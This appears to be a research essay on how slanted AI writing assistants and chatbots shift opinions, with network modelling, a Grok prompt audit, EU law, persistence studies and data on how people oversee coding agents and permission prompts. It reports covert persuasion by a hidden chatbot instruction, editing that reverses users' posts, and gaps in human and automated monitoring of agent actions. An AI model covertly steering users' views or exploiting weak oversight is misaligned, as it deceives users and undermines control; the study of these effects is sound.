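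Tone may explain part of the shift, including the exception for atheism. In many of the published examples, the edited post is warmer and more uplifting than the original. Warm tweets that mention faith are probably religious more often than not, so added warmth could lower a tweet's score on atheism without changing its argument. For example, the score of a tweet about being scared of ending up as a vicar fell from 0.23 to 0.06 after Gemma 3 27B added a request for prayers, though neither version takes a position on atheism.

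Tsirtsis and colleagues checked that their scores respond to opinions by adding instructions to Gemma 3 12B, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent. The bias moved in the expected directions. On abortion, it weakened and then reversed as the instruction became more conservative. However, this check would not detect a constant error caused by tone. Human readers could determine whether there is such an error by rating the original and edited posts without knowing which was which.

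### An editor as an "invisible neighbor"

To estimate the effect on a whole network, the researchers adapted a model that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone holds an opinion between 0 and 1 and updates it in rounds, mixing the opinion they started with and the opinions they see in other people's posts. The new element is an AI editor between the writer and the reader:

x(t+1) = Λx(0) + (I − Λ)W f(x(t))

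- x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions in round t, and x(0) is the list of opinions they started with.
- Λ is a table with each person's stubbornness, λ, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Stubbornness is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to her starting opinion.
- I is a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so I − Λ contains the remaining weight, 1 − λ, that each person gives to other people.
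- W is a table of influence. The number in row i and column j is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and each row adds up to 1.
- f is the edit, which turns the opinion a writer holds into the opinion that readers see in her post.

For their mathematical analysis, the researchers assumed a simple kind of edit:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is the opinion that the editor leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the writer's own opinion that the edit keeps. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8, editing changes the opinion in a post from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53.

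With this edit in the first formula, each person's next opinion has three parts. Someone with a stubbornness of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.3 to her starting opinion, 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to what other people really think, and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to ν. The effect is the same as giving her an extra friend whose opinion is always 0.8 and carries 7 percent of the weight. The researchers call this friend an "invisible neighbor", and everyone in the network has the same one.

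### How a shift of 0.03 can grow

Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5 and is equally stubborn, with m at 0.9 and ν at 0.8. Since they all hold the same opinion in every round, it doesn't matter who follows whom, and W drops out:

next x = 0.5λ + (1 − λ)(mx + (1 − m)ν)

With λ at 0.3, the first edit moves every post by 0.03. Readers give those posts a weight of 70 percent, so their opinions move by 0.021, to 0.521. In the second round, their posts start from 0.521, the editor shifts them again, and opinions reach 0.534. They reach 0.543 in the third. The steps get smaller because the further people move from their starting opinions, the more strongly those opinions pull them back.

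Opinions stop moving when next x equals x. Setting the two equal, solving for x and subtracting 0.5 gives:

shift = (1 − m)(1 − λ)(ν − 0.5) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

- If λ is 0.3, the shift is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.63) = 0.021 / 0.37 ≈ 0.057.
- If λ is 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.027 / 0.19 ≈ 0.142.

So the final shift is 1.9 times the size of a single edit in the first case and 4.7 times in the second. Tsirtsis and colleagues proved that the same multiplier applies to the average opinion when people start with different views, as long as they are equally stubborn and each person has the same total influence on others.

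A network can also dampen the bias. The final shift exceeds a single edit only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which here means a stubbornness (λ) below about 0.47. At λ = 0.5, opinions move by 0.027. The result therefore depends heavily on λ, whose values the researchers chose rather than measured.

### Simulations on real networks

The researchers then ran the model on data from real social networks. The largest part of their analysis used a Twitter network of 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the simple edit with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's actual edits on each topic, and assumed that only some users had their posts edited.

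The simulation used real connections between users, but randomly assigned each user a starting opinion of around 0.25 (against) or 0.75 (in favour) and a stubbornness close to a chosen average. In the abortion example, 40 percent of users started out in favour, so the average opinion was about 0.45. Without AI, the average stayed on the "against" side for all 100 rounds. The larger the share of users with an AI editor, the further the average moved towards support.

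When 60 percent of users had every post edited, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the editor's average bias on the starting opinions, the largest ratio the researchers report. Shifts were greatest when users were not very stubborn, opinion was almost evenly divided, and the editor favoured the smaller side. The researchers found similar results on Facebook and Google Plus networks.

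Opinions shifted more on topics with a larger editing bias, but the simulation's equations nearly guarantee this. When editing anti-abortion tweets, Gemma 3 12B reversed about three times as many as GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer commercial model, so simulations with Luna would probably have produced smaller shifts.

### Changing the assumptions

Everything after the edited text rests on assumptions about writers, readers and companies. Rerunning the worked example with a stubbornness of 0.3, and changing one assumption at a time, gives an idea of which ones matter:

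| Change to the example | Final shift |
|---|---|
| None | 0.057 |
| Writers use the editor for 60 percent of posts | 0.037 |
| Writers use the editor for 10 percent of posts | 0.007 |
| Readers mentally correct for half of each edit | 0.031 |
| Half of the outside influence on people comes from unedited sources that stay at 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Half of the editors pull towards 0.2 instead of 0.8 | 0 |
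| The editor also exaggerates differences from the middle by 10 percent | 0.091 |

Use of the editor is the easiest of these to check. The researchers' main example was LinkedIn's tool for improving posts, which LinkedIn has since replaced with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*. People can still paste their posts into a chatbot, and many evidently have AI write the whole post. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study by Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, that flagged 40 percent of long LinkedIn posts and 30 percent of short ones as fully AI-generated. That makes heavy use of an AI editor plausible on LinkedIn, but these figures are for fully generated posts rather than edited ones, and other networks may differ.

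Writers may also accept edits selectively. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left most AI drafts unchanged, but people in the 2023 experiment accepted less from an assistant they disagreed with. If opponents of gun control reject edits that soften their posts while supporters accept edits that strengthen theirs, the average opinion still shifts, but by less. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a version of the model in which people with strong opinions on either side used AI less often. Surprisingly, the average opinion moved further in the direction of the AI's bias. They don't explain why, and didn't test a version in which people reject only the edits that go against their views.

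The assumption about readers is harder to defend. In the model, a reader takes the score of an edited post as the writer's opinion and moves towards it. But she may have understood the original, in which case she would learn little from an edit that raises the score from 0.70 to 0.97. She may also discount polished posts if she suspects AI. However, Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs were slightly more persuasive than human ones, so some effect on readers is likely. The model also leaves out any change in the writer's own attitude when she approves an edit, which could make the total effect larger.

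People also get their opinions from family, television and work, but in the model they learn only from one another's posts. Adding outside influences (fifth row of the table) brings the final shift below the 0.03 caused by a single edit.

The last row concerns the shape of the edit. Because m is less than 1, the simple formula pulls everyone towards ν, so a keen supporter at 0.9 comes out slightly milder, at 0.89. Several of the published edits instead make the writer seem keener. An editor that exaggerates can affect the network more than the formula predicts. The simulations avoid this problem because they use curves fitted to real edits.

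The editor is also unlikely to stay the same, because companies replace models, rewrite hidden instructions and withdraw products, as LinkedIn did. If the slant disappeared, the simulated opinions would drift back to where they would have been without it, because everyone keeps some attachment to their starting opinion. A round has no fixed length, so we can't tell from the simulation whether any of this would take days or years, or whether a real person's shift would fade before the next slanted post arrived. AI models trained on edited posts could keep the slant going. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues on that kind of feedback, but leave it out of their simulation.

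The influence of rival assistants would cancel out only if their slants differed. On these topics, the measurements suggest that they mostly don't, even between American and Chinese models, perhaps because their training data overlap. Operators could still instruct them to lean in different directions. If people on each side then chose an assistant that leaned their way and mostly read posts by their own side, the average opinion might stay the same while the two sides moved further apart.

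### Grok's explanations of posts about abortion

X has an "Explain this post" button that prompts Grok to give background on another user's post. xAI publishes the instructions Grok follows for this, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature and test whether the company's choices affected its slant. They used 78 tweets about abortion from 2016 that were still online, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok produced three claims about each tweet in each of five runs, 1,170 in total, and GPT-5.4 classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

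When a tweet was pro-choice, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported its position and 10 percent opposed it. When a tweet was pro-life, more than half of the claims supported it and only 4 percent opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same tweet, Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life tweet than a pro-choice one (95 percent interval 9 to 38).

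They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. The third is to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is online slang for being unafraid of controversy.) Including this guideline increased the gap by 20 points (interval 11 to 28), and without it the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

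This is good evidence that the guideline caused most of the slant, since the tweets, the model and the judge stayed the same. GPT-5.4 may have misclassified some claims, but that would explain the result only if it made different mistakes with and without the guideline. The University of Oxford's summary attributes the slant to the phrase about mainstream narratives. But the researchers removed the whole guideline, so the word "based" could be responsible instead.

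The audit covered decade-old tweets on one topic and didn't test whether anyone's opinion changed. A reader who presses the button can still see the original post, so the explanation doesn't replace the writer's words as an edit does. Grok's slant on abortion was opposite to that of the editing models, which moved posts in the pro-choice direction. On a network that used both, the two slants could partly offset each other.

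### What European Union law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues consider the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and conclude that it is legal in the European Union for an AI tool to slant a user's post. They describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024. Most of its rules, and the powers to enforce them, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

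The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The researchers doubt that slanted edits would count, because the Act's examples concern illegal, false or discriminatory content. Stricter rules apply to AI intended to influence an election, but a company that offers to polish posts has no such intention, even if its tool has that effect.

The Act's transparency rules come closer. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

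| Use of AI | Duty under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Text auto-completion | No duty to tell writers that they are interacting with AI |
| Grammar correction and minor polishing | No mark needed |
| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | The tool's provider must add a machine-readable mark |
| A private person posts AI text in a personal capacity | No duty to label it |
| A professional or company publishes AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

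The third row means that the law covers some of the edits in the study. But the mark shows only that AI produced the text, not that the text favours one side, and readers need software to detect it. The provider also has to know which edits changed the meaning. A company that tells its model to preserve meaning may assume that its tool only polishes text, even when the model reverses what some posts say. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of tools already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so it is too early to know how well they work.

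The exception for reviewed text applies only if the reviewer has relevant knowledge and deliberately examines the substance, including checking facts. A spelling check or cursory approval isn't enough, so most of the quick acceptances in the experiments on writing assistants wouldn't qualify. But a careful reviewer could confirm every fact in a one-sided post and still approve it, because the rule doesn't require anyone to look for missing arguments.

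The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, among other things. Tsirtsis and colleagues think slanted edits could harm both, but doubt that judges would agree without evidence of a causal link. The simulations can't supply that evidence, but a platform could gather it by randomly assigning users different editing tools and then surveying the people who read their posts.

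One case may clarify what the law requires. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Grok's functions on X include providing context for users' posts (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, 2026), but the scandal behind the case concerned sexualised images of real people, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what regulators could hope to achieve against more contested kinds of harm if they can't enforce the law in a case like this.

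Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU can enforce its rules against large American companies. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users, and X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in that case.

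## How long the shifts last

No published study appears to have asked people their opinions again days or weeks after they wrote with a slanted assistant. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people minutes after they finished writing, and the later experiments on political issues also used a survey after the task. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (May 2023) reported that the team was looking into how long the effects last, but no results seem to have followed.

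The closest long study of AI-assisted writing looked at people's ideas rather than their opinions. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students through a week of creative tasks and a survey 30 days later. Students who used ChatGPT produced work that was more creative only while they had it, but their ideas remained more alike after they stopped. With so few students, this is weak evidence that AI text can have a lasting effect. Better evidence on how long shifts last comes from research on chatbots, altered survey answers and judgement tasks.

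### Eight weeks of passing remarks

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly gave 1,422 of them a version with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. When a conversation touched on subjects like jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences against the user's position on basic income, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used an unmodified chatbot. The other 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

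The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to many everyday subjects. They also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the people with the slanted chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and economic topics to the home page, which raised the figure to 60 percent by the end. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, or roughly twice per person.

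| Shift towards the chatbot's side (95 percent interval) | Eight weeks of passing remarks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Position on a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The effect of the passing remarks is borderline. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, but the usual two-sided confidence interval just touches zero.

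The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the difference between the two columns. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, their average shift was 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The remarks were also shorter, as the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

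The comparison also favours the open conversation because the survey followed it immediately, whereas some of the passing remarks were weeks old. The shift was 0.10 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous week. The shift appears to fade, but the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and people who had just been discussing money may differ from the rest.

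Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. Their main experiment therefore can't show how long either shift lasted, including the 21-point one.

### How fast a chatbot's influence fades

A pilot on the same platform did include follow-ups. In July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 4,423 people to a chatbot that argued that social media is good for mental health, or to one that gave both sides. They then paid people to discuss social media with it and repeated the same five questions for about nine weeks. If the shift halves every h weeks, then after t weeks it will be:

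shift = 0.17 × (1/2)^(t/h)

The drop from 0.17 to 0.10 in the first three weeks gives an h of about 3.9. The last column shows what this predicts for the later surveys.

| Approximate weeks later | Measured shift (standard deviations) | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Each measurement has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the half-life could be much shorter or longer than four weeks. The researchers also hadn't registered the pilot in advance.

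Some shifts faded faster than others. Belief that scientists agree social media is harmful fell by 0.19 and was still 0.10 lower after eight weeks. Belief that social media does more good than harm for people's mental health, the item closest to the question in the 2023 writing experiment, rose by only 0.07, and three weeks later the change was no longer distinguishable from zero. People may remember a claim about the evidence longer than they hold a changed opinion.

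The effects of openly persuasive chatbots have also faded by more than half. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, when researchers contacted people again. At those rates, the shift of 0.36 on basic income would shrink to between 0.05 and 0.15. The passing remarks moved the people they reached by about 0.07, so much of the tenfold gap might disappear within a month or so.

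*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found shifts that lasted two weeks, though only 47 people completed the follow-up. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that people became less confident in their views after a chatbot argued against them, and that this effect lasted up to 21 days. A chatbot that argued for their views didn't make them more confident. If writing assistants work the same way, they would have a lasting influence mainly on writers who disagree with the suggestions, and those writers also accept the least text.

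All this suggests that the attitude shift of about 0.2 in the 2023 experiment would probably have shrunk to 0.1 or less within a month. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.1, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group at the follow-up, four times as many as for 0.2. With fewer people, they might well find no shift and conclude too quickly that the effect had gone.

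### What the chatbot result implies for writing assistants

A slanted writing assistant also can't easily promote a view on an issue such as basic income when the user is writing about something else. On Velez and colleagues' platform, only about 0.7 percent of conversations concerned the midterm elections, even though these took place a few weeks after the experiment. People probably don't write about any single political issue much more often than they chat about it, so an operator that wanted to change opinions on one issue through email suggestions would have few opportunities.

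An assistant has far more opportunity to influence people when they write about the issue, though. In the writing experiments, people saw one slanted suggestion after another on a single question, while the chatbot had only one or two sentences. The pilot is the better comparison because its participants also had a task that kept them on the subject. The initial shift in the pilot was 0.17, close to the 0.19 and 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found.

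Users may also stop using an assistant they find biased. People with the slanted chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated the normal one (0.12 standard deviations) and were slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11). They didn't use it significantly less during the experiment, but they were being paid to use it then.

The biggest difference is that nobody in this experiment wrote down the chatbot's argument as their own. Someone who posts about basic income may have to defend the post, which stays online under her name, whereas she could forget a remark. If putting a view in one's own words makes a shift last longer, the chatbot results would understate the lasting effect of a writing assistant.

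### People who defended answers they never gave

Research on choice blindness comes closest to testing this. In these experiments, people make a choice and the researchers secretly swap it for another. Many people don't notice the swap, and they go on to give reasons for a choice they didn't make.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether this changes opinions for longer than a few minutes. In two experiments in Sweden, 372 people used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements from 0 to 100. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale, so someone who had agreed that the state should take over schools from local councils might now see her answer shown as disagreement. Everyone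 read their answers aloud, and a random half also had to explain them. Anyone could change an answer that looked wrong.

People corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later, before the researchers told them about the trick. For the answers people had accepted, the two experiments combined give these average shifts towards the false answer:

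| What people did with the altered answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Read it aloud | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Also gave reasons for it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

After a week, 41 percent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second were still on the opposite side from the person's original view. For answers the software had not changed, the figures were 12 and 17 percent.

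These shifts are much larger than any in the writing experiments, but the table includes only people who failed to correct the altered answer, and they had been less sure of their views from the start. A fairer test compares all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which to alter. On that comparison, a single false answer shifted people's views by about 12 or 13 points after a few minutes. After a week, the shift was 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

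The evidence that giving reasons strengthens the effect is weaker than it looks in the table. People who had to give reasons corrected more of the altered answers, so those who still accepted them may have been unusually easy to persuade. Across all the altered answers, giving reasons made no statistically significant difference in either experiment. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer also didn't change their minds more.

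Accepted suggestions, like altered questionnaire answers, leave a person with a record of an opinion she didn't fully form herself. When she rereads her post a week later, nothing marks which sentences the assistant wrote. She may take the whole post as evidence of what she thinks, as self-perception theory predicts, and her memory may not correct her. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted altered answers to a questionnaire later remembered 68 percent of them in the altered direction. That result also casts doubt on the 2023 experiment's method of asking writers afterwards what they used to think.

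But the Swedish participants believed that the answers were entirely their own, whereas a writer knows, at least when she accepts a sentence, that the assistant suggested it, and she can blame the software if she later disagrees. The researchers also reversed people's answers, while a writer is more likely to accept a suggestion she half agrees with. The two situations become more alike as writers forget which sentences they typed themselves.

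People seem to quickly lose track of which AI-written text they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot responses, then sometimes presented the rejected one as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to report 91 percent of the swaps. But they had little reason to care about those responses, and Wu didn't test whether their preferences changed later.

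The effect on political behaviour is less certain. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). People detected no more than 22 percent of the changes, and some changed how they intended to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found no such change in voting intentions in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). People there were also less confident in altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Taya and colleagues in which swapped choices between faces changed people's preferences at first, but not a week later.

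### Whether small shifts add up

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) shows that repeated exposure to a biased AI can make people steadily more biased, at least within a session. Participants saw a group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. The first 50 people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, and an image classifier trained on their answers did so 65 percent of the time.

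Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. Their initial answers, which they couldn't have copied from the classifier, were "more sad" 50.7 percent of the time in the first of six blocks and 61.4 percent in the last. A group who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

In a similar task with moving dots, people thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the measured influence was the same. They misjudged how much the algorithms had influenced them, much like the writers who denied that the assistant had affected them.

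A political opinion is harder to shift than a snap judgement about faces. People have no stake in whether 12 strangers look sad, and they may sensibly treat the classifier as a guide to the right answer. The classifier also gave them 300 answers in one sitting, more than most people would get on a political issue in years. The bias was approaching the classifier's own 65 percent, which suggests it would not have grown much more. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out whether the bias lasts.

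In the basic-income experiment, seven surveys over eight weeks showed no sign of a growing shift. People were also compared by how many openings for persuasive remarks their earlier conversations had offered. The top third saw an average of 1.87 such remarks and the bottom third saw 0.78, but the top third didn't shift more. This test was too weak to settle whether more remarks produce a larger shift. If every remark had the same effect, the average shift of 0.034 from 1.2 remarks per person would mean about 0.03 per remark. The top third should then have shifted only about 0.03 more than the bottom third, which is well within the test's margin of error.

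Fading also limits how far repeated shifts can build up. Suppose that a person writes about an issue once a week with a slanted assistant, that each session moves her by 0.02 standard deviations, and that shifts halve every 3.9 weeks, as in the pilot. About 84 percent of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next, so it levels off at:

0.02 / (1 − 0.84) ≈ 0.12

That is six times the effect of one session, assuming the twentieth session works as well as the first. That assumption is doubtful if the assistant keeps offering the same few arguments. If she stopped using it, half the shift would fade in about four weeks.

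## Code, permission prompts and wrong answers: how well people check what they approve

This section covers code, computer commands and legal citations that people had a chance to check before they approved them. Unlike an essay about social media, these can be plainly wrong. When a writer accepts a slanted sentence in such an essay, researchers can't tell whether the writer failed to check it or agreed with it. Excel's conversion of gene names into dates was also an error, but it happened without users' approval.

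### Accepting code first and checking it later

In 2022, GitHub Copilot suggested code to programmers inline, in grey text. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues had 21 programmers use Copilot on a task that took about 20 minutes. Straight afterwards, the programmers watched a recording of their session and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or checking a suggestion.

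The programmers accepted 34 percent of the 1,024 suggestions they saw, with individual rates from 14 to 61 percent. Some of these acceptances were labelled "deferring thought for later", which meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it afterwards. This made sense because the editor added colour, which made the code easier to read, only after they accepted it. Also, when Copilot supplied code line by line, the first line might make little sense without the rest.

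The programmers used this label 61 times. If each use stands for one accepted suggestion, they put off checking about one in six of the roughly 350 suggestions they accepted. They checked 53 percent of these immediately after accepting them, which leaves about 29, or 8 percent of all accepted suggestions, that they checked later or never. They edited 53 percent of the suggestions they accepted before checking, compared with 18 percent of those they checked first, so they did carry out many of the postponed checks.

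The share of code that nobody checked could be higher than this suggests. None of the 12 labels described accepting a suggestion without intending to check it, and people may not want to tell a researcher they did that. But the programmers spent 22 percent of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, so they weren't careless in general.

Provisional acceptances inflate the acceptance rate, so Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting how many accepted suggestions remain in the code after some time, such as ten minutes.

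### When agents write most of the code

Acceptance rates for single suggestions are becoming obsolete because many programmers now use coding agents, which take a request in ordinary language, then edit files and run commands by themselves. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) looked for traces of agents in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and estimated that 22 to 29 percent of the projects used them.

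With an agent, the nearest equivalent to an acceptance rate is the share of its code that a person commits, or saves to the project's permanent history. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In 41 percent of the sessions, an agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code. Such sessions rose from less than 20 percent of the total in February 2026 to more than half in recent months.

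Programmers committed 59 percent of the code that agents wrote and chose to leave out most of the rest. An earlier release of the same data, with about 6,000 sessions, gave 44 percent, which is the figure *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites.

People committed 65 percent of the agent's code in sessions where it did nearly all the work, compared with 56 percent when both wrote some. Baumann and colleagues point out that the code may have been better or people may have looked at it less closely. Their security results support the second explanation. A program that scans for known weaknesses found about 3.8 times as many per line in code from these sessions as in code that people wrote themselves. The comparison isn't decisive, because people may give agents different kinds of projects, including ones where security hardly matters.

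In about 46 percent of turns, the same programmers corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that something had failed. Both findings could be true if people were mostly checking how the program ran rather than reading its code. Someone who runs a program and sees a blank page can complain without reading any of the code. A security weakness usually causes no visible fault, so running the program wouldn't reveal it.

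Reading everything an agent produces would also take a long time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each user prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Based on a model's analysis of the transcripts, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

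Users who left more to the agent didn't get worse results, though. Those whom the model rated as experts in their task set off 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices, and their sessions were about twice as likely to end in a success that could be confirmed from the logs. Experts may give clearer instructions and know which parts of the result to inspect. But success was confirmed through signs such as passing tests, which can miss the same hidden faults that running the program can miss.

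### Approving commands one at a time

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

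An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't show that anyone was inattentive. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a reviewer who blocked every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.5 percent, more than real users did.

Anthropic contrasts the 3 percent of permission prompts that users reject with the 39 percent of plans they reject when Claude proposes one before starting work. This shows that users don't approve everything by reflex, but the two decisions are different. Users can respond to a plan by saying what they want, and rejecting it may just mean asking for a change, whereas a routine command to list some files gives them little to object to.

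Anthropic paid for a study that tested whether people notice a dangerous permission prompt. In it, 1,053 professional testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had been changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time. They rejected it about 17 percent of the time early in a session, and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the people who saw it after 50 or more prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

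These testers also had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because the project wasn't theirs and a command that deletes files is not very alarming in an environment built for a study. The company also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why Claude Code would stop asking for most approvals. Auto mode, which replaces those requests, uses software to check each action, and that software blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

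Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that real users could be three times as vigilant and still miss most dangerous commands. The study also gives an idea of how much a human reviewer would add to the automatic check:

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The software missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those (5 percent). They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes were independent of the software's, so the commands the software missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Anthropic still recommends that users review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

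A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks already switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command.

### From approving to interrupting

A user who stops approving each step may have stopped paying attention, or may have started supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how two habits differ between new and experienced users:

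| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code runs without any approvals | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts it | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder is more sceptical, and its heading for the same figures says that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

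Anthropic had Claude classify why users interrupted it, and the results give the sceptical reading some support. In about 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had got what they needed. If a third of experienced users' interruptions were corrections, these users corrected Claude mid-task about once every 33 turns.

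It's also unclear whether experience changed anyone's habits. The figures compare accounts with different amounts of use, and people who complete 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Following the same users from their first session would show whether their habits changed.

Watching the agent and interrupting it when necessary can still work better than approving each step. Someone who answers a hundred prompts in an afternoon has little attention left for the one that matters, and the paid testers rejected very few dangerous commands after 50 prompts. A person who checks the result every few minutes instead of each step has fewer things to judge and more context for judging them. If the agent has edited the wrong file, she can restore the old version.

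This works only if she can undo the damage. In a sample of almost a million agent actions by Anthropic's business customers, about 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a client. That is a small share of single actions, but agents take many. If each action has a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a run of n actions is:

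1 − 0.992ⁿ

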